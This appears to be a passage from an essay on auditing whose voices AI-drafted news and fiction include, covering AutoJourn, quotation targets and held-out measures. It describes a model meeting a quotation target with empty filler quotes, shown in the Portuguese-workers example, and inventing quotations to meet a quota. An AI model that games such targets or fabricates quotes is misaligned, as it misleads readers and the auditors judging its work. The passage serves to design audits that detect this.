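In multi-perspective drafting, a model collects several viewpoints before it writes. *AutoJourn* (Ghosh, Mosharafa and Groh, 2026) describes a system that reads a Reddit discussion and uses GPT-4o to list reasons for agreeing and disagreeing. The system then merges both sides into a summary, writes a news article and offers to rewrite any sentences that another program flags as biased.

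In tests on two datasets, GPT-4o's reasons covered a wider range of meanings than the other models' did. Rewriting reduced the bias score by 82% to 92%, but the score came from the system's own detector. Ghosh and colleagues did not measure who the articles quoted, and balancing opinions, like balancing left and right in news summaries, doesn't guarantee that any packer is quoted. The rewriting step could also cause harm if it neutralizes an angry packer's quotation like any other biased sentence, because the quotation would no longer be what she said.

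### Proposals, and how to meet a target with empty lines

The most obvious proposal is to tell the model whom to include. In summaries of parliamentary debates, an instruction to give all speakers equal attention made no significant difference to the bias towards early or late ones. A request for a specific number of quotations is easier to follow, but it is also easy to satisfy badly. Asked to quote at least three Portuguese workers, a model might write:

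> "It is a sad day," said Maria Silva. "This place was like a family," said João Costa. "We hope for a better future," said Ana Pereira.

Compare this with a single line from one of them:

> "The company told the English shift on Monday and us on Thursday," said Maria Silva.

The first version has more speakers than the second (three to one) and more quoted words (17 to 12), but none of its speakers tells the reader anything about the closure. Raising the target to six workers would only add three more statements of regret. A target for quoted words has the same weakness, since a model can meet it by making each statement longer.

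Another proposal is to count the speakers in a draft, tell the model what is missing and ask for a revision. The BBC's 50:50 teams do something similar with their guests, but they can find new people to interview. For fiction, the feedback should describe what characters say as well as how much they speak. "No Portuguese character gives a reason for anything she does" is harder to satisfy with an empty line than "add two quotations". The auditor should also keep at least one measure, such as the deletion test, out of the feedback and use it to judge the final drafts. If quotations increase but the deletion test shows no improvement, the model has probably learned to pad.

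People from the group can notice problems that these measures miss. *TALES* (2025) had GPT-4 write stories about people from particular parts of India and asked participants with that background to highlight what was wrong. Reviewers may disagree, so an audit needs several, and their comments are more useful as explanations than as another score.

In news, the model could choose from a numbered list of real quotations, and an ordinary program could copy the chosen ones into the article. This would stop the model from altering the quotations, though it could still choose the dullest ones or introduce them unfairly. The instructions must also allow the model to fall short of any target for the number of people quoted. If the reporter's notes contain interviews with only two Portuguese workers, a model that has to quote six can comply only by inventing the other four. Interviewing more workers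 would be a better way to meet the target.
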